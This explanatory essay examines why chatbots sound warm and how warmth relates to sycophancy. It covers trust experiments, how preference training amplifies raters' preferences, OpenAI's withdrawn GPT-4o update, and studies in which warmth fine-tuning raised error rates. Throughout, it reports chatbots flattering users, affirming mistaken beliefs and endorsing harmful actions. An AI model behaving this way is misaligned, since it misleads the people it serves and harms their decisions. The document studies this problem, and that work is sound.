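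This result is worrying for anyone who picks an adviser by how pleasant the conversation is, but warmth may not be the cause. The instructions for the extroverted adviser also made it more agreeable, more open, less neurotic and less conscientious than the other adviser. Its lower conscientiousness might explain the bad advice, and any of the other differences might explain the trust. The result also doesn't show that people relied more on the extroverted adviser. They may have followed both advisers equally and got worse information from the extroverted one.

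### Why the results differ

The "neutral" chatbots in the two experiments by Yazan and his co-authors were already fairly warm. The one in the quiz scored 4.78 out of 7 for warmth, against 5.66 for the warm version, and the neutral assistants in the flood experiment were also above the midpoint of the scale. Each experiment raised perceived warmth by only about 0.9 points. Kadambi and colleagues tested a range about three times as wide and found that trust stopped rising at medium warmth. If that holds generally, it could explain why the flood experiment found little or no effect on trust. An ordinary commercial chatbot is probably closer to the medium level than to the minimal one, so making it friendlier may not make people trust it more.

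Kadambi's participants met every version in turn, while participants in the quiz and the flood experiment met only one. Meeting every version makes differences in warmth easy to notice and may hint that the researchers expect the ratings to change. Kadambi's participants therefore probably rated the versions further apart than they would have if each person had met only one.

The researchers also created warmth in different ways. In the quiz and flood experiments, they kept the facts or arguments the same and added praise, emojis and friendly phrases. This isolates manner well, but the warmth is rather superficial, and some people may have learned to skip over it. Kadambi's team gave the model detailed instructions about both tone and content, and it wrote each reply from scratch. The warm versions could therefore have been more helpful or agreed with the user more, as well as sounding friendlier.

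The topic of conversation may matter too. In Kadambi's experiment, people who discussed relationships or healthy living rated the chatbot as more human than those who discussed history or biology did (4.09 against 3.32), but they didn't trust it significantly more. According to the paper's abstract, personal topics amplified the effects of warmth. But the reported comparison shows that some ratings were higher on personal topics overall, not that warmth made more difference there. The quiz and the flood experiment can't test this, because neither dealt with anything personal.

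Some evidence suggests that people care whether a friendly tone suits the occasion. Dolan (2026), in *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, describes a study by Zhang and Zhao of AI systems that give moral advice. People's trust depended on how well the system's style matched both the seriousness of the situation and the choice it recommended, not just on whether it was friendly. *Beyond the Machine* proposes that warmth helps when an AI assists someone, as a tutor does, but may look like fake empathy when the AI makes the decision itself, as in automated hiring. This prediction still needs testing.

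Age could explain some of the differences, as Kadambi's participants were much younger than those in the quiz and the flood experiment, whose average ages were 46 and 41. All three experiments took place in a single session, so their length can't explain the differences, but it limits what they can show about people who talk to the same chatbot every day. In a week-long experiment by Gressel and colleagues, participants felt more emotional trust in a language model than in a human partner, but the experiment didn't compare a warm model with a colder one.

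The stakes were also low. Participants in the flood experiment didn't have to live behind the barrier, and a wrong answer in the quiz cost only ten pence. People might ignore a chatbot's tone when a mistake would be serious, or they might find a reassuring tone more persuasive when they are frightened. These experiments can't show which is more likely.

### Does warmth come first?

*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) repeats the common claim that people judge one another's warmth before other qualities, though the evidence for it is mixed. The chatbot experiments can't show which quality users judge first, because participants gave their ratings only after reading the replies.

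Whether warmth or competence matters more seems to depend on the outcome. In Kadambi's experiment, warmth had more influence on how human the chatbot seemed and how close people felt to it, while competence had more influence on how much they trusted it and how useful they found it. Yazan and colleagues cite a survey from China in which warmth had the stronger influence on trust in AI. But people who like a system may rate it highly on both warmth and trust, so Kadambi's experiment is better suited than a survey to showing what causes trust, though only 58 people took part in the relevant half.

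If competence does count for more, it may be because users seldom wonder about a chatbot's intentions. The traveller at the station has to consider that the stranger might be a thief, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about nineteenth-century history has little reason to worry about more than a wrong date. Intentions would matter more if a chatbot on a shop's website kept recommending the most expensive phone, and McKee and colleagues' finding about aligned interests suggests that people would then see it as colder. To test this, researchers could vary both whose interests a chatbot appears to serve and how friendly it sounds. They would also need to compare it with human advisers who answer the same questions with the same degrees of warmth and competence, because people may judge a human source of historical dates mainly by competence too.

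## How does training for human approval make chatbots sound warm?

The "neutral" chatbots in the quiz and the flood experiment seemed fairly warm before the researchers added any praise or emojis. Much of a chatbot's friendliness comes from its training, especially preference training, in which people choose between replies and developers train the model to write more of the kind people chose. Even if raters only slightly prefer friendly replies to curt ones, this training can make a chatbot friendly nearly all the time.

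### Learning from text and sample conversations

A language model learns from human writing that includes condolence letters and patient advice as well as insults and tax forms. Suppose it has to continue a forum post in which a man asks whether rice left out overnight is safe to eat. A kind answer is a likely continuation, but so is a joke at his expense or someone else's question about chicken.

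Fine-tuning on sample conversations makes helpful answers much more likely than jokes. OpenAI fine-tunes ChatGPT on "ideal responses" written by people or by existing models, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). If an existing model sounds friendly, its replies can pass that manner on to the new model.

Sample conversations show what a good reply looks like, but not which of two good replies people prefer. To find that out, developers ask people to compare replies.

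### Turning choices into rewards

Suppose that two replies both tell the man to throw the rice away, but only one starts with "Good thing you checked!", and that 65% of raters prefer this warmer reply.

Training needs a score for each reply, which developers call its *reward*. The usual way to get rewards from choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

chance that raters pick A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

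If two replies have equal rewards, each wins 50% of the comparisons. The larger the gap, the more often the reply with the higher reward wins. Rearranging the formula gives the gap between the two replies about rice:

reward gap = ln(0.65 / 0.35) ≈ 0.62

Raters can't compare every reply a chatbot might give, so developers train a second program, the *reward model*, to predict which replies raters would prefer. If raters preferred friendly openings in the comparisons about rice, wine stains and train times, the reward model will probably give a friendly opening a high score in a conversation about tax too.

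### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Developers next train the chatbot to produce replies with higher rewards. If they maximised the reward alone, the model could drift into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. They therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the earlier model, and maximise

average reward − penalty weight × divergence from the earlier model

The divergence is zero if the new model gives every reply as often as the earlier model did, and it grows as the two models differ more. Suppose the earlier model gave the two replies about rice equally often, the curt reply has a reward of 0, the warm reply has a reward of 0.62, and the penalty weight is 0.2.

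| Share of warm replies | Average reward | Divergence | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 65% | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| 96% | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 100% | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The best result comes at about 96%. Beyond that, the extra reward is worth less than the extra penalty. A formula gives the same answer directly:

new odds = old odds × e^(reward gap / penalty weight)

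Dividing 0.62 by 0.2 gives 3.1, and e^3.1 is about 22. The odds of the warm reply therefore rise from even to 22 to 1, a probability of about 96%. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use this formula in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* to analyse this kind of training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

With a penalty weight of 1, the model would give the warm reply 65% of the time, as often as raters chose it. A lower weight exaggerates their preference. At a weight of 0.2, the model would give the warm reply 73% of the time even if raters chose it only 55% of the time.

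The result also depends on how often the earlier model gave the warm reply. If it did so only 10% of the time, the same training would raise that to about 71%. If it never did, the new model wouldn't either. So the model learns the friendly manner from human text and sample conversations, and preference training makes it common.

The calculation uses only the raters' choices, the earlier model's habits and the penalty weight, so it doesn't depend on the model's aims. The same calculation would apply if 65% of raters preferred replies with semicolons.

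Real training only approximates the formula. Shapira and colleagues point out that reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons and that training doesn't reach the exact optimum. The 96% figure is therefore more reliable for the direction of the change than for its size.

### What do raters reward?

The 65% figure is invented, but Sharma and colleagues (2023) analysed real choices in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, using comparisons that the AI company Anthropic had collected to train helpful chatbots. They described each pair of replies by 23 features and estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choice. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply they preferred. Raters also favoured truthful replies, other things being equal.

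A reply can agree curtly or disagree kindly, so agreement isn't the same as warmth. A good chatbot also agrees with a user who is right, for example one who says that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta therefore asked whether the agreement that raters reward is deserved. They had a language model rate how far replies in three sets of comparisons agreed with the user, on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. When they checked the model on a closely related judgment, it matched the majority of human labellers on 92% of 299 examples.

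| Set of comparisons | Who chose | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers asked to pick the more helpful reply | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Raters in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this preference weak. The most common result was a tie, with both replies agreeing with the user equally. But even a weak preference in the data can have a strong effect on the chatbot. When one reply was more agreeable, it won about 59% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. If raters had that preference between two particular replies, training with a penalty weight of 0.2 would raise the chatbot's chance of giving the more agreeable one from 50% to about 86%. In practice,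 the preference varies from question to question, and a good reward model would pick up some of that variation.

### Where approval and honesty come apart

Raters like honest answers as well as agreeable ones, so training for their approval probably makes a chatbot more honest on many questions. It is less likely to have this effect when raters can't tell which answer is honest.

Suppose the friendly reply tells the man his rice will be fine, while the curt one correctly tells him to throw it away. Raters who know about rice pick the curt reply. The rest can judge only the tone, and 65% of them pick the friendly one. If 40% of raters know about rice, the friendly reply wins 39% of the comparisons, and training with a penalty weight of 0.2 cuts its share from 50% to about 10%. If only 10% know, the friendly reply wins 58.5% and its share rises to about 85%. The two replies tie when about 23%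 of raters know the right answer. Training exaggerates the raters' majority preference, whether it is right or wrong.

Shapira and colleagues found that existing reward models gave higher rewards for correcting a user's mistake more often than not, but that exceptions were common. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief about the answer. For each question, a language model wrote 64 replies that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The replies that went along with the mistake got higher rewards on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

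The researchers then had a chatbot write several replies to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. The more replies they chose from, the more often the chosen reply agreed with mistakes on questions where the reward model scored agreement higher, and the less often it did so on the others. This is good evidence that the reward model's scoring determines whether the chatbot shifts towards or away from agreeing with mistakes.

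Corrections can earn higher rewards on average than agreement, even when raters usually prefer agreement. Suppose an agreeable reply wins 60% of its comparisons with each of nine ordinary corrections, but only 1% of those with a tenth, excellent one. It wins about 54% overall, but the ten corrections have a slightly higher average reward because the Bradley–Terry formula gives a lopsided result much more weight than a close one. A model that can already write an excellent correction could therefore learn from these ratings to write more of them.

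*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can solve the problem. A choice between two replies doesn't record whether the rater thought the winner was better or just more agreeable. That is a good argument against collecting more of the same data, but the choices also depend on who makes them and what they are about. These are some of the gaps that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found for different kinds of claim, in percentage points:

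| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Disputed, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Wrong, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The researchers conclude that raters' preference for agreement is often largest where agreement is appropriate, which counts against the simple idea that raters teach chatbots to flatter. The top row supports this conclusion. But in Chatbot Arena, the largest of the eight gaps they highlight is for mistaken claims about morals or relationships, where a user most needs someone to disagree. Raters for Community Alignment slightly preferred disagreement on such claims. The researchers suggest that the instructions and the choice of raters may explain the contrast, though the three sets also contain different conversations.

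Even if the claims in a training set were correct and raters were right to reward agreement, a model trained on their choices might learn to agree with claims in general.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

Developers can also collect approval from users through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each reply. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT after adding this feedback to the rewards used in training. OpenAI later said the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. It changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

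In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account adds that a thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong. But user feedback can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

People who press these buttons are rating replies to their own messages. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes the bias worse, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer a reply that agrees with it, while an independent rater might not have the same belief. They didn't test this, but it would help explain why user feedback is riskier than paid raters' choices.

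OpenAI's checks before the release didn't stop the update. Its automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy at that stage and decided to go ahead, which it later called "the wrong call". The trial with users relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. Since the training had also rewarded thumbs-ups, a model that had become sycophantic was likely to do well in the trial.

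This is unusually direct evidence from a developer, but it can't show how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed, because OpenAI had combined several changes, including to how the model used memory. OpenAI also described its explanation as an early assessment. At the time, it had no evidence that memory broadly increases sycophancy, but later research makes it more plausible that memory contributed. In tests of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a profile of the user directly before a message increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

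After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each release and treat problems with a model's personality as a reason to hold the release back, even if users liked the model.

### Liking a chatbot and learning from it

Other experiments have compared what users like with how well a chatbot serves them. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini: one told to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful, two told to be sycophantic to different degrees, and one given no special instructions. Each version answered neutral questions, and questions where a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer. In a separate study, 198 people used one of the versions to get feedback on two emails they had drafted, and a language model scored the emails from 0 to 5 before and after.

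| Version | Correct on neutral questions | Correct after pressure | Average gain in email score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 53% | 82% | 0.34 |
| No special instructions | 54% | 60% | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 54% | 45% | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 54% | 9% | 0.24 |

Another 200 people each used one of the versions to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. The accurate version averaged 3.66 out of 5 for respect, and the strongly sycophantic one averaged 4.47. The accurate version also scored lower on satisfaction than all three others, and lower on trust than the version without special instructions.

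People in this study didn't learn more from the version they liked more, judging by their final emails, which were about equally good whichever version they had used. However, the emails were short and fairly easy, so the study could have missed differences that would appear in harder work. People also rated the chatbots after discussing opinions, while the researchers measured accuracy on factual questions, so nobody knowingly preferred a wrong answer.

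The sycophantic versions scored no better with users than the version without special instructions. That version was already quite agreeable. In three standard tests made up of two-choice questions, it took the user's side 72% to 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. Kadambi's participants also trusted a very warm chatbot hardly more than a moderately warm one. Extra flattery may win little more approval for a chatbot that has already gone through preference training.

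Users can also rate a chatbot lower for being right. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 novices worked on problems with more and less sycophantic chatbots. One participant rated a chatbot as unreliable because they still didn't believe its diagnosis after it had explained their misconception. With the highly sycophantic chatbot, participants corrected fewer of their misconceptions and did worse, and most didn't notice the sycophancy. One who did notice a difference thought it might come from how they had phrased their messages.

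*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule. An ordinary chatbot's replies made people less likely to discover the rule and more confident. Unbiased feedback led to about five times as many discoveries.

People who value honesty may reward agreement without realising it. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three experiments in which participants saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. A rater trying to pick the fairer reply could therefore pick the more flattering one.

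Users' preference for agreement gives companies an awkward incentive to keep chatbots sycophantic. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, the published version of Cheng's work on personal conflicts, found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Participants trusted and preferred the sycophantic replies regardless of their style, so a friendly tone can't be the whole explanation. According to Fortune (2026), 13% more participants said they were likely to return to the sycophantic chatbot than to the non-sycophantic one. They said this after a brief trial, and the figure doesn't show whether they came back.

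### Making a chatbot warm on purpose

Developers also choose a chatbot's personality deliberately. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year, all focused on personality and helpfulness. Its Model Spec, a written description of how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. Its expert testers check whether a new model feels "helpful, respectful" and in line with the Model Spec. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) say in *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want to hear* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Replika and Character.ai are increasingly designing chatbots to be warm.

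A developer can shape a model's personality at several stages. Writers can produce sample conversations in the style the developer wants, and the rewards can include a score for how well each reply fits a written description. After training, standing instructions can adjust the style further, as they did in Naveed and Fain's four versions. So a chatbot may sound kind because raters preferred kind replies, because its developer asked for kindness, or both.

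There is a good case for asking chatbots to be warm. A woman who has just found a lump may stop reading if the reply opens with a survival rate, and a reply that opens with sympathy can give her the same facts. A student who gets a kind correction may ask another question. OpenAI reports that people have come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, where a cold answer could do harm even if it were true. Such kindness can help the user whether or not it also brings in customers.

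It is difficult to make a chatbot kind without making it flatter people. Naveed and Fain couldn't tell whether people disliked the accurate version's disagreement or its tone, because their instructions changed both. If the tone was the problem, a warmer version might have won more approval without losing accuracy. However, training a model to be warmer can also change what it says.

Written criteria for warmth carry a similar risk. Developers sometimes replace human raters with a language model and give it a list of qualities to reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for qualities that might lead such a judge to favour sycophantic replies, and selected 20, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They trained a small model with judges that either emphasised or played down these qualities. After 1,000 training steps, emphasising them led to about 3 percentage points more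 inappropriate agreement than playing them down. When the researchers chose qualities at random instead, sycophancy rose in some cases and fell in others.

A developer who wants a supportive chatbot could therefore try defining support in the judge's criteria. If the criteria require only that a reply be supportive, the judge may give high marks to one that tells the man his rice is fine. The developer could add that a supportive reply also warns people about mistakes that might make them ill.

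## What else changes when a chatbot is made warmer?

A chatbot can kindly tell a man to throw away his rice, or curtly tell him that he can eat it. Warmth is a matter of manner, while sycophancy is a matter of what the chatbot endorses. If the man hopes to eat the rice, he might get any of four replies:

| Manner | Goes along with him | Corrects him |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | "Good thinking to check! It'll be fine, so enjoy it." | "Good thing you checked! I'd throw it away, because it could make you ill." |
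| Curt | "It's fine to eat." | "Throw it away." |

A developer who makes a chatbot friendlier hopes to turn "Throw it away" into the kinder warning, but may get "It'll be fine" instead.

### Training five models to sound warmer

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models to be warmer: GPT-4o, Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b. For training data, they took 1,617 conversations, containing 3,667 replies, from a public collection of ChatGPT logs. They had GPT-4o rewrite each reply as if it came from the user's closest friend, without changing the facts.

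To measure warmth, they used the old language model GPT-2 to calculate how likely each reply would be after different openings:

warmth = ln(probability after "My friend said" / probability after "The stranger said")

If GPT-2 assigns a reply three times the probability after the friendly opening, the score is ln 3, or about 1.1. The full measure also uses a lover, a mentor and an idol on the warm side, and an enemy, an examiner and a dictator on the cold side. It therefore measures a reply's manner, specifically whether it sounds like something a friend would say. Human raters also found the fine-tuned models' replies warmer than the original models'. The scores rose steeply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so the researchers tested the models after two passes.

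### How many more mistakes did they make?

The test had 500 questions each on general knowledge, common misconceptions and medicine, and 125 on conspiracy theories. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the model and the question set. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. After adjusting for differences between models and question sets, the average increase was 7.43 points.

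The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the example of the claim that coughing prevents a heart attack. Most models correctly reject this claim, but a warm one might say that coughing can sometimes bring relief.

The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions. When the user expressed sadness, for instance by saying that nothing was going right, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 points higher than the originals'. When the user expressed admiration for the model, the gap narrowed to 5.24 points. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference.

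In another version, the user stated a wrong answer, such as that London is the capital of France. The warm models' error rate was then 11 percentage points higher than that of the originals. But it was already about 6.8 points higher on plain questions, with no added remarks or beliefs. So only about 4 of the 11 points reflect a greater tendency to go along with the user's mistake, and the rest reflect a general loss of accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues also describe the warm models as about 40% more likely, in relative terms, to affirm a mistaken belief.

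The study's abstract gives the increase in errors as 10 to 30 percentage points, which is higher than most of these averages. The 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, helps to explain why. Its figures differ slightly from the published ones, but it breaks them down by model. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost:

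| Model | Plain question | User is sad | User states a wrong answer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama-8b | 0.2 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Llama-70b | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32b | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |

Half of these 20 losses are at least 10 points, but none of GPT-4o's are that large. The headline range seems to describe the models and situations with the largest losses. About 7 points is a better summary for an ordinary question.

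### Did warmth cause the mistakes?

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to warmth, so the researchers gave the models a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge and a set of math problems. The warm models did about as well as the originals, except for Llama-8b, which scored 8.6 points lower on the multiple-choice test. The other four apparently kept their general abilities and became less accurate mainly when they answered in their own words.

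The warm models also wrote shorter replies, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors. Adjusting for length reduced the effect of warmth only from 7.43 points to 6.99.

Warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates, so the training hadn't weakened their safeguards in general. Refusals could still have affected the accuracy comparison, because the researchers excluded questions that a model declined to answer, except those about conspiracy theories. According to the preprint, Llama-70b declined 633 medical prompts before warmth training and 50 afterwards, and Llama-8b went from 708 to 56. If the original models declined the questions they found hardest, excluding those questions would make them look more accurate than they were. This may exaggerate the gap for the two Llama models. It can't explain the whole result,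 because the other three models declined few medical prompts before or after training and also became less accurate.

The strongest evidence that warmth matters comes from training models to be colder. The researchers had the same conversations rewritten to be direct, concise and unemotional, and fine-tuned three of the models on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. According to the preprint, the cold replies were made by removing the warmth from the warm ones. Any factual errors introduced by the warm rewriting would therefore probably have carried over, yet the cold models stayed accurate. However, the cold replies were also more direct, and directness may itself help accuracy.

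The researchers also instructed three models to be warm without fine-tuning them. The losses in accuracy were smaller and less consistent than after fine-tuning, though they reached 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b when users stated wrong answers. But a warm manner doesn't always make a model less accurate. On plain questions, the warm instructions raised Llama-70b from 78.1% correct to 82.5% in the preprint.

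### Why might a warm style bring mistakes with it?

People often soften the truth to protect a relationship. A woman whose friend shows her his dreadful first novel may praise the dialogue and not mention the rest. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warm wording and this kind of accommodation occur together in the human text that models learn from. If so, training a model to write more like a close friend would also make it less likely to contradict people. They also suggest that human raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness in earlier training, and that fine-tuning amplified the result.

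If accommodation is the cause, warm models should lose the most accuracy when the right answer contradicts the user. The results partly fit this, since warm models lost more accuracy when users stated a wrong answer. But they also did worse on general knowledge questions where the user had expressed no opinion. The preprint gives an example of a mistake that wouldn't spare anyone's feelings. Asked to name the deadliest war in which the United States didn't take part, the warm GPT-4o chose the Second World War and added that the United States had played a significant role in it.

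Another possible explanation is the training data. The instructions for the warm rewrites included validating the user's feelings and offering reassurance, which is already close to sycophancy. A model trained on thousands of reassuring replies might learn to reassure people about facts as well. If so, a friendly tone without the reassurance might reduce accuracy less. The experiment can't separate the effects of tone and reassurance, because the rewrites changed both at once.

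It is also unclear how well the results apply to current chatbots. The five models date from 2024, and commercial developers may use more elaborate training that protects accuracy better. The test messages were also somewhat artificial, since people rarely express despair when asking a trivia question. But the researchers report early evidence that warm models also affirm users too readily when giving personal advice, a common use of chatbots.

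The researchers define sycophancy by a model's replies alone, and the study didn't test what the models were trying to do, if anything. A warm model that told a sad user the Earth is flat might have been trying to please him, or it might only have learned that replies to sad people tend to be agreeable, and its reply would look the same either way.

### How often do chatbots take the user's side?

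Trivia questions have right answers, but people also ask chatbots questions that may not, such as whether they treated a friend badly. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, by Cheng and colleagues, examines what it calls *social sycophancy*, in which a model affirms a person's actions or self-image. A model can do this even while contradicting the person, for example by telling someone who writes "I think I did something wrong" that they did what was right for them.

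The researchers compared 11 models with people on 3,027 requests for advice. The human answers came from professional columnists and from popular replies on Reddit, an online forum. The models also sided with the poster 51% of the time on 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They endorsed the action 47% of the time on 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a signature. One Reddit poster had left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree because the park had no bins. The top human reply was that visitors should take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable".

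The paper's best-known figure is that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* repeats this wording but gives the gaps for each model in percentage points. The 49% is almost certainly a difference in percentage points too. In Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, among replies that took a clear side on a request for advice, 39% of those written by people endorsed the user's action, compared with an average of about 87% for the models. That is a gap of 48 percentage points, but in relative terms the models endorsed users more than twice as often. A relative figure can't be calculated for the Reddit posts, because the researchers chose posts where the human rate was zero.

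These rates leave out replies that didn't explicitly approve or disapprove, which made up 57% to 86% of replies to the requests for advice, depending on the model. If we count every reply, the models explicitly endorsed the user about 25% of the time and people about 12%. The models are still more agreeable on average, but the gap shrinks to about 13 points, and two of the 11 models were roughly level with people. The human baseline may also be unusually blunt, because strangers on Reddit have less reason to be tactful than friends do.

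### Agreement affected people more than tone did

In one of three experiments, 804 people imagined being the person Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. One of the disputes was about a man who announced his wife's pregnancy at a family Christmas, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Each participant read an AI reply that either took their side or said they were wrong. Both kinds of reply came in two styles, one warm and personal and the other neutral and machine-like.

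In a second experiment, 801 people were told that a similar reply came from either a person or an AI. In a third, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past. The table shows the effect of agreement, compared with disagreement, on participants' ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to apologise or make amends |
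|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone varied | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, stated source varied | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Tone had no significant effect on either rating. Whether participants thought a person or an AI had written the reply also had no significant effect on the ratings, although they trusted the reply more if they thought a person had written it. In messages to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had read a reply that disagreed with them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read one that agreed.

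Agreement also raised participants' *moral trust* in the AI, meaning how far it seemed truthful and genuine and to have integrity and goodwill, by 6% to 9%. Tone again made little difference, though agreement raised moral trust slightly less in warm replies than in neutral ones, a borderline result. In the flood-barrier experiment, praise and emojis also did little to make an assistant seem more honest. People may judge a chatbot's intentions more by whether it agrees with them than by how friendly it sounds.

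The experiments had no neutral condition, so they can't show how much of the difference came from agreement making people surer of themselves and how much from disapproval making them doubt themselves. The researchers tried neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval. In the live chat, the disagreeing chatbot treated every participant as being in the wrong, though some may have had nothing to apologise for. The imagined disputes are better evidence of harm, because independent readers had already judged the person to be at fault. All of the ratings came straight after the exchange, so they don't show whether anyone later resolved their dispute.

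One possible reason for the effect is that the agreeable chatbot mentioned the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies, while the disagreeing one mentioned it much more often. People who hear only why they were justified have less reason to consider why the other person was upset.

### Can a chatbot be both warm and accurate?

Ibrahim and colleagues propose training models with rewards for both warmth and accuracy. For example, if correctness earns 1 point and warmth earns 0.5, a warm, correct reply scores 1.5, a cold, correct one scores 1, and a warm, wrong one scores only 0.5. Their own fine-tuning did not score accuracy, because the models learned by imitating warm replies. Accuracy is fairly easy to score in answers to trivia questions, but much harder in advice about a family quarrel.

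They also suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. They leave open whether either method would preserve both warmth and honesty.

The live chat in the study by Cheng and colleagues suggests that a model can at least be told to disagree kindly. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o, and the preprint shows that the researchers instructed both to stay polite, respectful and empathic. One took the user's side, while the other disagreed with everyone. But it disagreed because the researchers had told it to, whereas a good adviser would first have to work out who was in the wrong.

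## Do the reasons for trusting warm people apply to chatbots?

Both chatbots in the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues were polite, so participants couldn't tell from politeness whether they were talking to the one that sided with every participant.

Among people, a warm manner is some evidence of good intentions. Warmth can be tiring to fake, people who cheat others can lose their reputation, and the feelings that lead people to help may show in their manner. These reasons depend on facts about people that may not hold for a program that generates text.

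### What does kindness cost a chatbot?

In an earlier example, a woman in trouble could trust someone who listened to her for a whole evening, because an uncaring person would have found it too much of a burden. If she types her troubles into a chatbot instead, each reply uses a little computing power, which the company pays for. But "I'm so sorry, that sounds exhausting" uses the same amount whether the chatbot goes on to give her good advice or to sell her a useless course. Since both kinds of chatbot can offer sympathy equally easily, she can't use it to tell them apart.

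A friend who spends the evening with her also can't spend it with someone else. A chatbot can hold thousands of conversations at once, so its attention to her takes none from other users. A busy service may slow down or limit messages, but these limits are unrelated to how good its advice is.

Making a chatbot warm costs the developer money, since people have to write sample conversations and compare replies. But a company that plans to exploit its users pays no more for this training than one that wants to help them.

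A company may lose more approval by making a chatbot tell users unwelcome truths than by giving it a kind tone. In Naveed and Fain's study, people were less satisfied with the version that put accuracy first, so a company that cared only about approval would have reason not to release it. Disagreement may therefore be better evidence of good intentions than a kind tone, although a developer could also make a chatbot disagree for show.

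### What can a company's reputation vouch for?

A chatbot's character may have a name and a friendly picture, but it has no job to lose if it gives bad advice, unlike a station porter who may be fired for stealing a suitcase. The company may lose customers, but it can give the next version a new name.

The company also has mixed incentives. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 subscribers each pay $20 a month, and that flattery keeps each of them for two extra months. The company gains $40,000. If five subscribers make a bad decision, blame the chatbot and cancel, and each would otherwise have paid another $200, the company loses only $1,000. But if a newspaper exposes the flattery and 250 such subscribers leave, the company loses $50,000, which is more than the flattery earned.

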